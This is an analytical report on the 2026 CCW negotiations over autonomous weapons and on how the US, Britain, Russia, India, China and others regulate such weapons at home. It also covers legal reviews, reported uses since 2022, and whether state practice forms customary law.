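There were three proposals at the conference, with very different timetables. The seven states leading the campaign for a protocol, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). They did not specify any prohibitions, presumably to avoid losing supporters over content before talks began. On 22 October a group of 50 states called for what seems to be the same timetable, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

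Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, offered a slower version the next day. His draft mandate set aside 15 negotiating days a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. This was five more days in total than in the seven states' plan, and it gave delegations another year to consult their capitals. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026.

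Before delegates could discuss any of this, they had to settle who could speak. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak, and that the main dispute was over the EU's right to do so. Russia did block the agenda on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute had no direct bearing on the outcome, but it used up time at a conference scheduled to last five days, and delay helps those who are content with a short, vague text. On Friday the headline of Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) still described the talks as stalled.

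*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the ending. It was written for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of it is second-hand because the decisive meetings were closed. A clear majority had backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, its operative parts were all in square brackets, the usual sign that delegations disagree. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

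On Friday afternoon the draft provided for a "framework protocol", an unclear term because the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about two in the morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, which were removed by half past three, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

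The majority had some leverage that it did not use. The Group's mandate was about to expire, and Russia had said in September that it wanted the Group to continue. Supporters of a treaty could have refused a weak mandate and let the talks lapse. That would have made a process outside the CCW more likely, which Russia says it wants to avoid. The supporters probably judged that too many of them, including France, would not have gone along.

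### A mandate with the legal form left open

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST's description of the draft final document, the Group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

In a release reprinted by Ziegler, the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward" and a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The two statements are compatible, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, allowed for both readings when she spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to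 more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) led with the agreement, while ABC News led with the lack of any firm commitment.

The Group's new mandate is to produce the instrument itself, which goes further than the parties' 2023 instruction to "further consider and formulate" a set of elements (quoted in United Nations, 2025).

The loss of the word "protocol" and of the reference to prohibitions and restrictions matters more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which campaigners have treated as the main defeat. Without that wording, a delegation can argue in 2028 that a list of good practices fulfils the mandate. The change of verb may matter less than campaigners fear. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee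 produced a binding treaty five years later. The CCW's 2007 mandate on cluster munitions used the word "negotiate", but the talks failed in 2011.

An open mandate can still lead to a treaty. The 2002 mandate that led to the protocol on explosive remnants of war also referred only to "an instrument", and the parties adopted a binding text within a year. But the large military powers were willing to accept that protocol, whose duties are heavily qualified by phrases such as "where feasible". This time the Group has to agree on the text by consensus, and the parties then have to agree on its legal status by consensus, so an opponent has two chances to block a binding result.

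Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating these weapons will have to do so outside the Convention. Article 8 offers a route within it, and 70 parties have backed negotiations, five more than the procedure requires. However, Article 8 also says that new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely cite that sentence at any conference held under Article 8.

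A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would avoid the problem, but the states most likely to lead it do not all support the idea. South Africa has warned against it, and in September Brazil called the CCW the best path, though it added that the objective could not be "indefinitely postponed".

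## National rules and practice compared with stated positions

In September 2026 the United States told the Group of Governmental Experts that neither human control nor human judgement has any status in customary law. Since 2012, however, it has required its own forces to design autonomous weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgement, and senior officials must check that the weapons meet this requirement. Most other governments, including some that want a treaty, have published nothing as detailed about their own armed forces.

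### Which American weapons need senior approval

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive has never banned autonomous weapons. It also does not require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. The Washington think tank CSIS tried to correct this misconception in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

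The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or systems that are not weapons. It applies to other weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, but exempts four kinds from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if the department does not intend to use them in any autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by engaging equipment in sudden or massed attacks;
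- supervised weapons that engage equipment to defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Any other autonomous weapon needs the approval of three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

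In the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and keeps each engagement within the time and area that the commander intends. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or request more input from an operator. The officials also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for test results, trained operators, a full legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

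A Phalanx on a warship is exempt from both reviews. The radar-hunting munition needs both because it attacks equipment but does not defend anything. The sentry gun at the closed border also needs both, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only attacks on equipment. The radar-hunting munition could pass both reviews and still endanger the clinic. It stays within its 100 square kilometres and destroys itself after two hours, as its commander intended, and the directive sets no maximum area or duration.

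The first exemption depends on the department's intent, whereas the Geneva characterisation of September 2026 depends on a weapon's capabilities. Just Security noted in July 2026 that the US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they could act with full autonomy. Commanders need specific approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use.

The directive's definition of a specific target group includes "a particular formation of enemy tanks" but not a general class or a particular model of tank. Three years later, In den Bosch made the same distinction for a "specific group of targets".

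### Waivers and secrecy

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirement for senior approval and the checks that go with it. The clause sets no time limit and does not require publication of the decision. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception, but another section still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, so a waiver would probably remove only the senior officials' check that a legal review had taken place.

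Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has its own history of drone strikes. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are or whether they have ever rejected a weapon. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say whether any weapon had gone through a review (2023) and was still largely silent on the subject in June 2026.

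The defence act for 2024 requires the department to notify Congress of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These provisions are law, but they govern reporting, not the weapons.

### What changed in 2026

Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, explained that the 2023 revision clarified the 2012 directive more than it changed it. The next revision could change more. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Defense Department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the Group adopted its report in Geneva. The department does not seem to have published an update, so the 2023 text remains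 the best guide to the rules.

The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and orders agencies to adopt AI faster. But it requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines both terms. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. In Geneva, the United States said that governments interpret "control" differently, and some delegations objected that terms like reliability had no shared meaning. The White House evidently thinks both terms can be defined well enough for American contractors and commanders.

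Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) was concerned that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise human judgement, and asked how the department would reduce the risks.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already decided to put much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence act that the committee finished on 10 June. The act would codify the review process and set out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its operation, and the weapon would have to record target selection data and logic. The act would also establish a repository of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urged the department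 to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it wanted more autonomous weapons as well as tighter rules for them.

If it became law, the committee draft would require most of what Ireland and Pakistan asked for in Geneva, including the traceability that negotiators dropped from the consensus report. But it would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated from its own bill and the House-passed bill. The June provisions will bind the department only if they are in that text and Congress enacts it.

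### The dispute with Anthropic and the new command

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. It labelled the company a supply chain risk (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The June memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

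The department reasonably argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its forces fight, and that a supplier able to switch off a system during a battle endangers soldiers. Anthropic argued that its models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The two sides did not really disagree about existing law. Directive 3000.09 allows these weapons after review, so "any lawful use" includes them, and the company's terms would have been stricter than the government's rules. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon was about to put Claude into such a weapon.

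Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is meant to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

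Many of the drones the new command buys will be remotely piloted, so its name alone gives little information about human control. Directive 3000.09 applies to the whole department, so it would also cover the command. However, the defence secretary, who wants the command to move quickly, is also in charge of rewriting the directive.

### What other governments have ordered

Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It sets out how project teams should apply the ethical principles in Britain's 2022 policy. Teams must assess ethical risks over a system's whole life, and senior officers must take responsibility for AI in their parts of the ministry. The directive covers all military AI and, unlike the American one, has no separate approval procedure for autonomous weapons. The ministry can amend it without Parliament's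 approval.

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022 and presented it to the Group the following year. The concept supports human control and compliance with international law, but does not set out a public test that a weapon must pass. This is consistent with Russia's position in Geneva, although outsiders cannot check which forms of control Russia has chosen.

India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These principles may improve a weapon's software, but none of them requires a human to make any decision.

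China has not published an order that applies its 2022 criteria for "acceptable" autonomous weapons to its own forces. Those criteria come from a diplomatic paper, so Chinese officers may have no orders to follow them. Israel has no public directive on autonomous weapons either, though it says military lawyers review its new weapons.

| Text | Status | Who can change it | Procedure for autonomous weapons |
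|---|---|---|---|
| US defence acts for 2024 and 2025 | Law | Congress | Only reporting to Congress |
| US memorandum of June 2026 | Presidential order | The president | None, but orders an update of the directive |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Departmental order | The Defense Department | Senior review before development and fielding |
| British JSP 936 | Departmental order | The Ministry of Defence | Risk assessment for all military AI |
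| Russian concept, 2022 | Policy | The defence ministry | None public |
| Indian framework, 2024 | Guidelines | The armed forces | Evaluation of all military AI |
| Chinese paper, 2022 | Diplomatic position | The government | None |

None of these governments has a public law that requires human control over each use of an autonomous weapon. A new minister could therefore abandon most of these commitments without a parliamentary vote. Austria, Brazil and Mexico, which lead the campaign for a treaty, are not known for detailed domestic rules of this kind. They can reply that they want obligations that bind all states, and that they have few of these weapons themselves.

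### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a state that buys a weapon abroad has to review it too. The article does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the result.

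More than 170 states have this duty, but usual estimates put the number known to have a standing procedure at 30 or fewer. Others may conduct reviews in secret or case by case. Many of these other states buy their weapons and probably rely on the seller's assurances, which is risky because the buyer may use the weapon in a different setting.

The ICRC says every state is arguably required to conduct legal reviews of weapons, because a state can't avoid using unlawful weapons unless it knows which ones are unlawful. This is a good reason to conduct reviews, but it does not establish a customary duty. A state can comply with a ban on indiscriminate weapons through luck or excessive caution, and too few states are known to conduct reviews for the practice to be general. The United States set up its review procedure in 1974, three years before Additional Protocol I was adopted, and presents it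 as policy.

Whether states must also review modified weapons depends on when a modification makes a weapon "new". In September 2026 the United States said the Group needed more time to settle this. But its own Directive 3000.09 already requires a legal review of any intended modification of an autonomous weapon. It also requires officials to repeat the senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval.

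Under this test, an update that lets the radar hunter recognise a newer version of a known radar would probably not need another senior review. Expanding its library from twelve signatures to thirty probably would, unless officials had originally approved the weapon for "air-defence radars" in general. The threshold is open to argument, but it is workable enough for the Pentagon, and American negotiators could have offered it as a starting point. They may have had other reasons for caution, since an international text would constrain the department much more than an order it can rewrite.

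Legal reviews may also become more hurried. According to a SIPRI briefing listed by UNODA, states conduct these reviews during procurement, and they are changing their procurement to adopt military AI more quickly.

### Weapons in use since 2022

Reports of "AI weapons" often group together systems that attack by themselves and software that suggests targets to people. The evidence is much better for the software and for older defensive weapons than for new weapons that search for their own targets.

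In January 2024, a defensive Phalanx system on the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. It is unclear from public accounts whether the weapon was in automatic mode, though the crew had little time to operate it any other way.

In the case closest to the radar hunter, India announced on 8 May 2025 that it had struck air-defence radars in Pakistan. Pakistan said it had brought down about 25 Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions. A Harop can home in on radar emissions by itself, but an operator can also watch through its camera, pick a target and call off the dive. Wreckage does not show which of these happened, so nobody outside the Indian military can say with confidence whether the strikes were autonomous.

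In Ukraine, most of the autonomy that both sides have confirmed is terminal guidance. A pilot chooses a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's software follows it for the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person selects the target.

The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone, which can recognise 64 kinds of Russian military equipment, had been used on a small scale to carry out attacks without human involvement. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims are plausible, but Saker had a product to sell and Ukraine was describing an enemy's weapon. Examining a captured V2U can show what its software is able to do, but not whether the drone chose its own target on a particular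 flight.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that Lavender, a system that recommends targets, had marked thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to check each target independently. An official at US Central Command said in February 2024 that the Maven software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions.

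These systems do not meet the Geneva characterisation, because people decide on each strike. But an officer with 20 seconds may have less influence over who dies than the radar hunter's crew, who at least studied a map. Critics raised a similar concern about the pace of such targeting at a Washington hearing on 16 September 2026, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed treating the whole software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Directive 3000.09 would then cover software that it now probably excludes.

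### Whether this conduct makes customary law

Customary international law depends on states' practice as well as their beliefs about the law. In 1969 the International Court of Justice said that this practice should include that of states whose interests are specially affected. For autonomous weapons, those states surely include the ones that build the weapons and the ones attacked with them.

Current state practice is strong evidence against a customary duty to have a person approve each target. Navies have operated the Phalanx for more than four decades, several armies have bought the Harpy, and governments do not generally claim that the lack of human approval for each strike makes these weapons unlawful.

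The evidence for a duty to remain able to intervene after launch is mixed. US Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, and China's 2022 criteria include a similar condition. But armies also use missiles that they cannot recall, and drones in Ukraine are built to keep going when their control link fails. The directive is also weak evidence that the United States believes international law requires such procedures, since American diplomats in Geneva deny that the law sets a separate standard of control.

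States' conduct fits best with a duty to foresee and limit a weapon's effects. American reviewers have to check the time and area of an engagement, 70 states called for appropriate control in 2022, and no government claims a right to launch weapons whose effects it cannot predict. But the existing rules on attack also explain this conduct. A commander who limits a search to ten square kilometres may be following the rule on precautions without believing in any further duty.

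Secrecy makes this harder to judge, because other governments cannot respond to conduct they do not know about. A government's response to an accusation also matters. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state that breaks a rule, but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule, tends to confirm the rule. If Ukraine accused Russia of letting a V2U drone choose its own target, and Russia insisted that an operator had chosen it, the denial would be some evidence for a duty of control, whether or not it was true. A reply that the law does not require an operator would be evidence against such a duty.

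Even if the majority's votes and statements produced a new customary rule, the United States, Russia and Türkiye could argue that they are not bound by it because they are persistent objectors. Türkiye's statement of 4 September 2026 on customary law looks designed to preserve that argument.

A government could test the law by protesting against a particular strike on the ground that nobody controlled the weapon. Pakistan, which has argued for rules on autonomous weapons longer than any other state, had an opportunity to do this in May 2025. It protested against the violation of its sovereignty and the deaths of civilians, but does not seem to have asked who or what had chosen the targets.
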